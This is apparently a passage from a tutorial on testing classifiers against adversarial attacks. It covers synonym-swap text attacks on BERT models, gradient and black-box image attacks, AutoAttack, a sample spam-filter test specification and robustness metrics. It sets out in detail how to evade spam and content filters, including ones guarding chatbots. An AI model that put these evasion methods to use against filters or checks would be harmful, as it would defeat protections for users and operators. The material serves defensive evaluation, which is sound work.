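Morris and colleagues did this with TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. They first showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side and asked them to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 as the passing mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those from GeneticAttack, an older attack, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

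Morris and colleagues warn that if a survey asks whether two texts are "similar", people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

They then used human ratings to find limits that would preserve meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole texts, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The attack applied these checks at every step of its search. The table shows how it performed against BERT classifiers before and after these changes.

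| Test data | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Service reviews (Yelp) | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

(In the last two tasks, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.)

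Nearly all of the fall in attack success came from the limits on meaning. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar check, the success rate rose by less than two percentage points on every dataset. When they removed only the limit on word similarity, it rose back to between 53% and 87%.

Morris and colleagues set the strict limits where judges agreed on average, so the limits also rule out some valid changes. These results therefore don't mean that almost all the original successes were invalid texts. In one film review, the original attack changed the classifier's label by replacing "passable" with "presentable", which arguably leaves the reviewer's verdict unchanged, but the stricter attack failed on that review. Validity also doesn't require preserving the full meaning, only the true label. The true success rate of synonym attacks on these classifiers probably lies between the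 two columns. Morris and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are relatively robust to the synonym attacks of the time, and add that some settings call for looser limits.

The loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. When Morris and colleagues gave the search methods from GeneticAttack and TextFooler the same limits on the one-sentence reviews, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's higher published success rate had suggested that its search method was better. GeneticAttack's method also needed far more queries under the loose limits, about 3,200 per review compared with 77 for TextFooler's, so a budget of a few hundred queries could reverse the ranking.

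### Whether readers notice

An altered text can keep its meaning but still look odd enough to make a reader suspicious. Morris and colleagues call the absence of such oddities non-suspicion. They tested for it by showing crowd workers an even mix of original reviews and TextFooler's versions. The workers correctly identified 69.2% as real or computer-altered, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With the stricter attack, they identified 58.8% correctly.

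In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) asked people for degrees of suspicion instead of a yes or no. They altered one-sentence film reviews with four attacks and collected about 3,000 ratings from 1 (very confident that a human wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The originals averaged 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42, both on the human side of the scale. Texts from TextFooler and another synonym attack averaged about 2.2, not significantly different from the originals. Texts from an attack that introduces typing errors averaged 2.55, and those from BAE, which gets replacement words from a language model, averaged 2.68.

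The share of altered texts that readers appear to detect depends on which ratings the researcher counts as suspicion. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count, readers suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If any rating above 1 counts, they suspected 71% and 61%. The gap is 10 points either way, so a detection rate for altered texts means little without the rate for originals.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found a much wider gap. Their participants judged 60% of the altered texts to be computer-altered but, according to Tonni and colleagues, only 21% of the originals. This may partly be because participants answered questions about grammar and clarity just before being asked who wrote the text, which could have made them look harder for faults. The two studies also used different mixes of attacks.

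Tonni and colleagues also checked whether standard measures of text similarity could replace human ratings of suspicion. The strongest correlation was only −0.14, so testers can't rely on a similarity limit to keep readers from noticing an attack. The researchers trained a model to predict suspicion, and its predictions correlated moderately with human ratings (0.52). When they added this model to TextFooler as a check, most judges found the resulting text more human than TextFooler's usual output in 18 of 23 pairs. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), proposed more checks that kept the attack from producing especially odd texts.

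All this evidence comes from English reviews with altered words or characters. None of these studies tested whole-sentence paraphrases, which may read more naturally.

### Small changes or usable messages

Researchers disagree about whether an attack must be hard to notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* states that adversarial examples have to be imperceptible. Limiting the size of changes is practical because a program can enforce the limit, different laboratories can apply it in the same way, and a small enough change to an image almost never alters its true label, so nobody has to check the label.

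Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom work under such a limit. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and in 2018 they found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes to see the fight. A spammer can write a new message as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to a mask only has to fool the phone's face recognition. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign.

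In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) make a similar case for text. They want researchers who claim a security purpose to test on security tasks and model attackers' real goals. As Tonni and colleagues summarise the argument, someone trying to get an insult past a content filter needs the insult to remain clear but doesn't need to hide that the text has been altered.

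Dyrmishi and colleagues take a middle position. They accept visible changes but argue that fake news, spam and phishing have to work on people after getting past the filter, so the text must keep its meaning and look as though a person wrote it. This argument is good in the case of phishing, where an awkward sentence may warn the victim. It is weaker for insults, and it doesn't apply to pirated material, whose audience wants it to get past the filter.

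The right limit on changes to the text therefore depends on who receives the message and what the attacker needs from them. When a filter guards a chatbot, the recipient is another program, so even badly garbled text is usable if the chatbot can still interpret it.

Tests with small changes remain useful because unrestricted attackers can make small changes too. A filter that fails such a test on valid texts will also fail against those attackers. A pass is much less informative because they aren't limited to small changes.

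### A sample specification for a spam filter

The specification below is for a filter that blocks advertising spam. The numbers are examples, and an operator should replace them with figures that match the spammers it faces. For phishing, the people checking messages should also rate how suspicious each one seems, with unaltered messages mixed in for comparison.

| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Filter | Current version, normal blocking threshold, no updates during the test |
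| Starting inputs | 500 spam messages, drawn at random from all spam received last month, including spam the filter missed |
| Attacker's knowledge | Black-box: sees only "blocked" or "delivered" |
| Successful outcome | The filter delivers an altered message that passes the human check |
| Permitted changes | Replace, add, remove or misspell words in the subject and body; links and contact details must still work |
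| Size limit | At most 10% of the words in each message |
| Query limit | 200 per message |
| Human check | Two people who don't know the purpose of the test must both agree that the message is spam and that its offer is the same and still clear |
| Failed checks | The attack may submit up to three delivered versions of each message for checking; if none passes, the attack on that message has failed |
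| Results to report | Spam caught before and after the attack, out of 500, and the number of versions that failed the human check |

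## Searching for inputs that fool the classifier

After setting the rules, a tester has to find altered inputs that obey them and fool the classifier. An attack uses information from the classifier to choose which changes to try. The most useful information is the gradient, which a white-box attacker can compute directly. Without it, black-box attackers usually need many more attempts.

### One step along the gradient

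The gradient measures how fast a score changes as each input feature increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that moves every feature by the same amount, ε.

Take a linear classifier with three features, weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.2, which is a constant added to every score. It labels an input malicious if the score is zero or more. For the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.4), the score is

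2×0.3 − 1×0.2 + 0.5×0.4 − 0.2 = 0.4

The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. To lower the score, the attacker therefore reduces the first and third features and increases the second. With ε = 0.15, the altered input is (0.15, 0.35, 0.25). The score falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.525, to −0.125, and the label flips.

The smallest step of this kind that reaches the boundary is 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, the score could fall by only 0.35, to 0.05, and the input would keep its label. The method is exact for a linear classifier, so no other attack within that budget could succeed.

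For neural networks with several classes, the attack uses the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss)

A single-step gradient attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, so it needs the least compute of any gradient attack. But the gradient describes the network only close to the original input, so the best direction may have changed after a large step.

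### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. (The name comes from minimising a function, although the attack usually maximises the loss.) With a limit of ε on the change to each feature, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
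3. Move every feature by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If a feature is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random point if time allows.

The attack succeeds on an input if any run produces a wrong label. Suppose an attacker starts from the original three-feature input, with ε = 0.1 and steps of 0.04. The third step would move each feature 0.12 from its original value, so the projection reduces that distance to 0.1. The score stops at 0.05, matching the calculation above.

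In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD to train and test networks. Their network for handwritten digits classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy was 95.6% under the fast gradient sign method, 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The last attack needs about 2,000 gradient computations per image, while the fast gradient sign method needs one.

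The gap can be much wider for a network without such training. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) attacked an ordinary digit classifier with both methods. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was 97.67% under the single step and 97.58% under PGD, but at ε = 0.15 it fell to 60.20% and 32.47%, respectively.

The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. Hummel and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.01, so an attack could move at most 0.2 from its starting point, too little to cross a region that extends 0.3 either way. Mądry and colleagues took at least 40 steps of 0.01 on the digits.

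Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. The team therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though this conjecture did not cover attacks that don't use gradients.

### Looking for the smallest change

PGD reports whether it found an adversarial example within a given budget. Minimum-distance attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label, so one run gives an estimate that a tester can compare with any budget. Like measured robust accuracy, this estimate is an upper bound on the true value.

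*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a formula to find the smallest step that would reach the decision boundary if the network were linear around the current input. It takes that step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats until the label changes. Since the steps can end exactly on the boundary, it makes the total change 2% larger to cross it.

On the three-feature classifier, one step is enough. If the attacker measures distance with the L2 norm, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights:

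−(0.4 / 5.25) × (2, −1, 0.5) ≈ (−0.152, 0.076, −0.038)

Here 5.25 is the sum of the squared weights. The perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.175. Moving every feature by 0.114 is the smallest change under L∞, but its L2 length is 0.198, so it is not the smallest under L2.

With several classes, DeepFool estimates the input's distance to each wrong label and moves the input toward the nearest one. The attacker therefore can't choose the target label, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out.

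On one digit classifier, DeepFool's average perturbation was a fifth the size of the fast gradient sign method's, but DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image instead of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates DeepFool's advantage in size, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the faster method with a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so it changed many images more than necessary. DeepFool doesn't guarantee the smallest change either, because each step depends on a linear approximation.

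The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches more thoroughly. It turns the two aims, a small change and a particular wrong label, into one quantity to minimise:

distance(x, x′) + c · f(x′)

The most effective version of f measures how far the target label's score trails the highest score among the other labels, and is zero once the target label leads. The constant c sets how much weight f gets relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails to flip the label, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. So the attack repeats the optimisation with different values of c to find the smallest that works. Trying ten values with 1,000 steps each would take 10,000 gradient computations per image.

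Small details in the formula can greatly change the attack's success rate. For an average target label, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when the gap used the network's raw scores, but only 44% of the time when it used the final probabilities computed from those scores. A tester who used the probabilities would have overestimated the network's robustness.

### Attacks without the gradient

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. Raising the first feature of the example from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the score from 0.40 to 0.42, so its weight is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The attacker can recover all three weights with four queries, one for the original input and one for each feature. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so 40 steps of PGD with gradients estimated this way would take more than 120,000 queries.

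Random search avoids estimating the gradient. Square Attack, a well-known example for images, changes a randomly placed square of pixels and runs the classifier on the new image. It keeps the change only if the correct label's score falls relative to the other labels' scores. It then tries another square, and the squares usually get smaller as the search goes on.

If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes leave the output the same, so the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Label-only attacks for images therefore often start with an input that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original. Suppose the attacker of the three-feature classifier starts from (0, 0.8, 0), which the classifier labels legitimate. The label is still legitimate halfway to the original but malicious three-quarters of the way, so the boundary lies in between. Two more halvings find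 a legitimate input about 69% of the way, at (0.206, 0.388, 0.275). Its largest change is 0.19, well above the minimum of 0.114. The attack then tries sideways moves along the boundary to get closer, and each query reveals only whether the new input is still labelled legitimate.

Attacking a substitute model avoids most of these queries but requires training the substitute. Success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Mądry and colleagues measured this on a CIFAR-10 network that was trained to resist PGD and had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients and to 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. When the substitute had the same design but ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, so a test based only on that substitute would have missed nearly all the failures.

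### AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose their own attacks and settings, which made their scores hard to compare. Some attacks also failed only because of poor settings. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that works on different image classifiers without tuning. The tester supplies the model, the images, the norm and ε.

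Two components are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. Each begins with steps of 2ε to move quickly around the permitted region. In a 100-step run, it first checks its progress after 22 steps and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found.

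These two components differ in the loss they maximise. One uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. When a network is almost certain of its label, the gradient of this loss can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, where logits are the network's raw scores. In its basic form, the ratio divides the correct label's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 5, it is (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the network look far more certain but leaves the ratio at 0.4. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong labels in turn, which covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10.

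The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack that also targets nine labels. The fourth is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. If any of the four finds an adversarial example for an image, AutoAttack counts the classifier as having failed on that image. At these settings, AutoAttack can run up to 1,900 gradient-based steps on a CIFAR-10 image, in addition to the queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four of them: the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, and CIFAR-10 networks from Carmon and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues.

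| Network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

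No single attack was strongest on all four networks. FAB did best of the four components on Wang and Zhang's network but didn't fool Xiao and colleagues' network on any image, leaving its accuracy at the clean level of 79.28%. On the digits, the best component was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images, so accuracy under the combined attacks is often lower than under the best one alone.

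For 48 of the 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For the other network, its result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. For 13 networks, the gap was more than 10 points. This is good evidence that a fixed set of varied attacks works better than the attacks most researchers had chosen themselves.

AutoAttack became the standard for images largely because it makes results comparable. It is the common test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also lists each model's best known robust accuracy, which can come from another attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the MALT attack later found failures it had missed.

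### Building an attack on text

AutoAttack's small numerical steps don't work on words. A gradient can suggest which replacement to try, as in Xu and colleagues' single-word attack, but the attacker still has to test whole replacements. TextAttack, an open-source library that Morris, Lifland and others released in 2020, divides such attacks into four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for example whether a spam message now has the label "ordinary mail".
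- The constraints rule out altered texts that break the tester's limits, such as a minimum similarity or a maximum share of changed words.
- The transformation generates candidate changes, such as synonyms or misspellings.
- The search method decides which candidates to try and in what order.

This division lets a tester change one part and keep the others. For example, Morris and colleagues compared two search methods under the same constraints and found the reverse of the published ranking.

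The most common search method is greedy word replacement, which makes the best available change at each step and never undoes it. Suppose a toy sentiment classifier starts every review at −0.6 and adds 1.0 for "charming", 0.7 for "clever" and 0.3 for "fine". It classifies a review as positive if the score is zero or more. The review "A charming film with a clever script and fine acting" scores 1.4.

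The attacker, who sees only the score, first finds out which words matter by removing each of the ten in turn. Removing "charming" lowers the score most, so the attacker starts there and tries three replacements:

| Replacement for "charming" | Its contribution | Score of the review |
|---|---|---|
| delightful | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| pleasant | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| quaint | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The attacker keeps "quaint" and tries three replacements for "clever". Choosing "shrewd", which contributes the least at 0.1, lowers the score by another 0.6 to −0.3. The classifier now labels the review negative, although "A quaint film with a shrewd script and fine acting" is still favourable.

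The attack took 17 queries: one for the original, ten to rank the words and six to test replacements. Three replacements for each of the ten words would allow more than a million possible versions. The greedy search avoids testing nearly all of them, but it can miss an effective pair of changes if neither looks promising alone.

Two early attacks made this approach well known. DeepWordBug (2018) ranked words by their effect on the classifier and misspelled the most important ones. TextFooler (2020) ranked words similarly but replaced the important ones with synonyms. Both are now mainly historical baselines for newer attacks.

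### What a text attack costs in queries

In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) tested their attack and eight older ones against a BERT sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews. The table lists the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 100.00% | 8.13% | 104,623.62 |
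| Adv-OLM | 94.22% | 3.67% | 2,583.73 |
| PWWS | 97.39% | 7.35% | 1,438.79 |
| BAE | 55.31% | 3.01% | 804.56 |
| BertAttack | 99.58% | 4.23% | 787.34 |
| TextBugger | 91.85% | 7.43% | 734.83 |
| TextFooler | 99.01% | 14.06% | 106.73 |
| E2A | 99.36% | 4.07% | 39.26 |
| Enhos and colleagues | 99.70% | 5.35% | 27.49 |

SememePSO improves a population of 60 altered texts over up to 20 rounds, so it can explore combinations that a greedy search would miss. It succeeded on every review but needed about 130 times as many queries as BertAttack, which succeeded on 99.58%. The attacks also differ in their constraints and transformations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. TextFooler's query count looks low for full-length reviews, because ranking the words alone takes about one query per word.

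The spam filter specification in the previous section allowed 200 queries per message and changes to 10% of the words. Only the last three attacks average fewer than 200 queries, and TextFooler changes too many words. A tester who picked one of the other attacks might conclude that the filter was robust when the attack had simply run out of queries.

Enhos and colleagues save queries by finding effective word replacements in advance. They attack a separate collection of reviews, record which replacements flip the label, and score each one. The score combines the replacement's effect on the classifier's confidence, its past success rate, and two other measures, one of which penalises changes in meaning. They store the replacements in two dictionaries, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. For a new review, the attack applies the highest-scoring replacements one after another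 until the label flips. It then undoes each change in turn to see whether the label stays flipped without it.

The average of 27.49 queries excludes those used to build the dictionaries. The dictionaries cover about 250,000 word pairs, which took less than an hour to score on one powerful graphics processor. The average also excludes the queries from 2,000 practice attacks that refined the scores. Without that practice, the attack needed an average of 29.11 queries, so tens of thousands of extra queries saved fewer than two per review. The practice would reduce the total number of queries only for someone who planned to attack a very large number of texts.

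An attacker can build the dictionaries by querying a substitute model, so the target never receives those queries. This version of the attack succeeded on 99.29% of reviews, with an average of 30.01 queries. Enhos and colleagues describe a final stage that needs only labels from the target, so hiding the classifier's scores would offer little protection.

The altered reviews mostly kept their true label. Five English teachers each judged 100 of them, and on average their judgments matched the original sentiment for 95.6. But the teachers rated the similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the wording clunky, so some altered reviews might fail a stricter check of whether they keep the original meaning or look suspicious.

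Query counts matter partly because a burst of nearly identical messages can reveal an attacker. *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) suggests that operators look for such sequences and temporarily block them.

### Why a fixed list is not a search

The easiest way to test a text classifier is to apply a prepared list of changes to its inputs and count the wrong labels. The test is fast and simple to repeat because the list doesn't depend on how the classifier responds, but it finds only the failures that those changes cause.

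Vitorino and colleagues compared the two approaches on five sentiment classifiers. An attack that drew its replacements from a predefined checklist used about two queries per text and fooled the classifiers on 10% to 40% of texts. BERTAttack, which searches for effective replacements, used 85 to 135 queries per text and fooled them on 80% to 100%. The checklist attack fooled DistilBERT on 30% of texts, and BERTAttack fooled it on all of them.

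Some of that difference comes from BERTAttack's looser limits. It usually changed two or three words, sometimes making the text less coherent, while the checklist attack usually changed one. Vitorino and colleagues don't say how many texts they attacked, but the sample may have been small, because every rate they report is a multiple of 10%. Even so, the gap is large and appears for all five classifiers.

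In the second part of their study, Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT to detect spam in text messages. It labelled 98.75% of the unaltered test messages correctly, catching 66 of 71 spam messages. They then applied the same fixed sequence of changes to each of a small set of spam messages: a few character substitutions, extra spaces and a harmless closing phrase. In the examples they show, the spam probability usually moved only slightly, and no message's label changed from spam to non-spam.

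This result shows how sensitive the filter is to those particular changes on those messages. It doesn't show that the filter would resist an attacker, who could alter different words, try other replacements and build on whatever worked. Hummel and colleagues make the same distinction, describing the experiment as a controlled robustness evaluation, not an automated attack.

The filter gave one of their messages a spam probability near zero before any change, so it was already getting through. The character substitutions raised the probability to nearly one, and the filter caught the message. The fixed sequence continued anyway, whereas a search would have discarded those substitutions and sent the original message.

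## Calculating the score and its uncertainty

After a search, the tester has a record of whether the classifier labelled each input correctly at first and whether the attack changed that. Calculating the score from these records is mostly counting, but the result depends on which inputs the tester counts, how many attacks and attempts each input must withstand, and how many false alarms the tester accepts.

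### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

For n test inputs, each with a true label y, robust accuracy is

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min [label of x′ = y]

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum covers every permitted version x′ of an input, including the unaltered one, so an input contributes 0 if any version fools the classifier. Testers can take the minimum only over the versions their attack tried, so the measured score is an upper bound on the true score. Detection under attack uses the same formula but counts only harmful inputs.

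The attack success rate has a different denominator:

attack success rate = inputs flipped / inputs handled correctly at first

For a filter, the two measures are related as follows:

detection under attack = detection before the attack × (1 − attack success rate)

The choice between them can reverse a ranking. The table compares two filters on the same 200 harmful messages.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
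|---|---|---|
| Caught before the attack | 190 of 200 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Lost to the attack | 76 | 35 |
| Attack success rate | 76 of 190 (40%) | 35 of 140 (25%) |
| Detection under attack | 114 of 200 (57%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |

Filter B has the lower attack success rate, but filter A stops more harmful messages. The attack success rate excludes the 60 harmful messages that filter B missed before any attack, although these also reach users.

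The two attack success rates also cover different sets of messages. Perhaps filter A catches the same 140 messages as filter B, plus 50 difficult ones that it barely recognises. If the attack gets all 50 through, filter A has lost only 26 of the 140 shared messages, while filter B has lost 35. Filter A would then be harder to attack on the shared messages, despite its higher attack success rate.

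Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often mislead people who test AI systems. Their main example is jailbreaking, or getting a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. They find that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that aren't comparable or don't measure what they are supposed to.

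Robust accuracy is easily confused with "adversarial accuracy". *Evaluation Metrics*, from HEART, an open-source library for testing AI models under attack, defines robust accuracy over all inputs and adversarial accuracy over only those the model classified correctly before the attack. Adversarial accuracy is therefore 100% minus the attack success rate, which matches the formula in *Metrics*, the documentation for Holistic AI's testing library. *Evaluation Metrics* suggests subtracting either figure from clean accuracy to measure the damage from the attack. This works for robust accuracy but not for adversarial accuracy, which has a different denominator from clean accuracy. For example, Filter B caught 70% of the harmful messages before the attack and has an adversarial accuracy of 75% on them, so the subtraction gives −5 points, which wrongly implies that the attack improved the filter.

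### How much the score could vary by chance

Another 200 messages would have given slightly different results. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for percentages. For a measured share p of n inputs, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

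For filter A's attack success rate, p is 0.40 and n is 190, which gives an interval of about 33% to 47%. For filter B, p is 0.25 and n is 140, which gives about 19% to 33%. The unrounded intervals don't quite overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The intervals for detection under attack are 50% to 64% for filter A and 46% to 59% for filter B. They overlap so much that filter A's lead of 4.5 points could easily be luck.

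Because both filters received the same messages, the tester can learn more by comparing them message by message. Filter A stopped nine more messages than filter B. If filter A stopped 30 that filter B missed, and filter B stopped 21 that filter A missed, the evidence is weak, since 51 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. If filter A stopped nine that filter B missed, and filter B stopped none that filter A missed, the evidence is strong, since nine tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way only about 0.4% of the time.

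The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 messages in a test, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to about 7%.

Neither interval accounts for the possibility that the attack was weak, and a stronger attack could push filter A's detection rate well below 50%. The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. If all 200 came from five spam campaigns, messages within a campaign would tend to have the same outcome, and the true uncertainty would be much larger.

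### Combining several attacks

A classifier is robust on an input only if every permitted attack fails on it, so testers who run several attacks should combine the results input by input. If one attack flips 30 of 100 correctly classified inputs and another flips 25, with 10 in common, together they flip 30 + 25 − 10 = 45, and 55% survive both attacks.

The average across the two attacks would be much higher, at 72.5%, since the classifier keeps 70% of its correct labels under one and 75% under the other. Adding weak attacks would raise the average further. With eight more attacks that flip nothing, it would be 94.5%, although the attacker could still flip the same 45 inputs.

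*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting this worst case for each input, although it notes that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. AutoAttack combines its four attacks the same way. The guide adds that without a combined figure, researchers may report that one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, which doesn't help much in choosing between them, especially if one attack is much weaker. But the combined figures are only comparable if both defences faced attacks under the same threat model.

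Averaging scores across attacks makes sense if the tester knows how often each attack occurs and attackers don't change their methods. But attackers can adapt, for example when a spammer whose misspellings stop working tries synonyms instead.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, show how much average and worst-case results can differ. They tested 16 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 with nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types included changes limited by the usual norms, shifts in colour, small movements of pixels and distortions from image compression. None of the classifiers had been trained on all nine types.

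Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each classifier with a reference network trained against the attack in question:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of the reference network

If the reference network gets 60% of images right under an attack and the tested classifier gets 30%, the ratio is 50. The best average over all 180 attacks was 67.76, but when Dai and colleagues ranked the classifiers by their lowest ratio, the best score was 3.30. Since the reference network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, even this classifier got at most 3.3% of images right under the attack that gave its lowest ratio, compared with 10% for random guessing.

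Different classifiers also led the two rankings. The one with the best average score had 88.87% clean accuracy, while the one with the best worst-case score had 72.47%. In separate experiments, longer training generally raised the average but lowered the worst-case score. Additional training data raised the average to 69.14 and made little difference to the worst-case score. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. No classifier averaged more than 38.48 against elastic distortions, which stretch and bend the image.

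The worst-case score is the lowest result for any one attack, so it is still higher than a score that counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all 180 attacks. It also depends on the list of attacks. A tester who doesn't expect anyone to stretch images could leave out the stretching attacks and get a much higher score.

### Distance to the nearest failure

A score for one budget doesn't show how well the classifier performs at other budgets. Testers can instead record the smallest perturbation that flips each input and take the median. In a toy test on five spam messages, the filter misses one message from the start, and the spammer must change at least 1, 2, 4 and 13 words to get the other four through. The missed message counts as 0, so the median is 2 words.

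The same numbers give a curve of accuracy against budget:

| Words the spammer may change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages still caught | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The median is the budget at which the curve first falls to 50% or below. The area under the curve summarises all the budgets in one number. In this example, adding up the shares for every whole number of words from 0 to 12 gives 4.0, which is also the mean of the five messages' smallest perturbations. The area equals this mean whenever the curve continues until it reaches zero, so it is sensitive to a few very robust inputs. Here, the message that needs 13 changes accounts for 65% of the area.

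To avoid this, testers can stop at a maximum budget and report the average height of the curve up to that point. For budgets of 0 to 4 words, the average is (80 + 60 + 40 + 40 + 20)/5 = 48%. The score depends on this maximum, so testers should report both.

A minimum-distance attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size in one run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that with a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the tester must either run the attack again for each budget or search for the smallest successful budget on each input. HEART recommends plotting performance against the attacker's effort, which can also mean the number of queries. For a content filter, a curve over queries shows how much protection the operator would gain by limiting the number of messages per account.

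Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *RoBIC*, criticise benchmarks that report accuracy at one arbitrary budget. They found that accuracy usually falls exponentially as the budget D grows:

accuracy at D = clean accuracy × e^(−λD)

Here λ is a constant describing how quickly a given classifier loses accuracy. The formula fitted their data very closely on average, so they could summarise a classifier's robustness with its half-distortion, the budget at which accuracy drops to half its clean level. The half-distortion equals ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. They measured D as the root mean square change to an image's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255.

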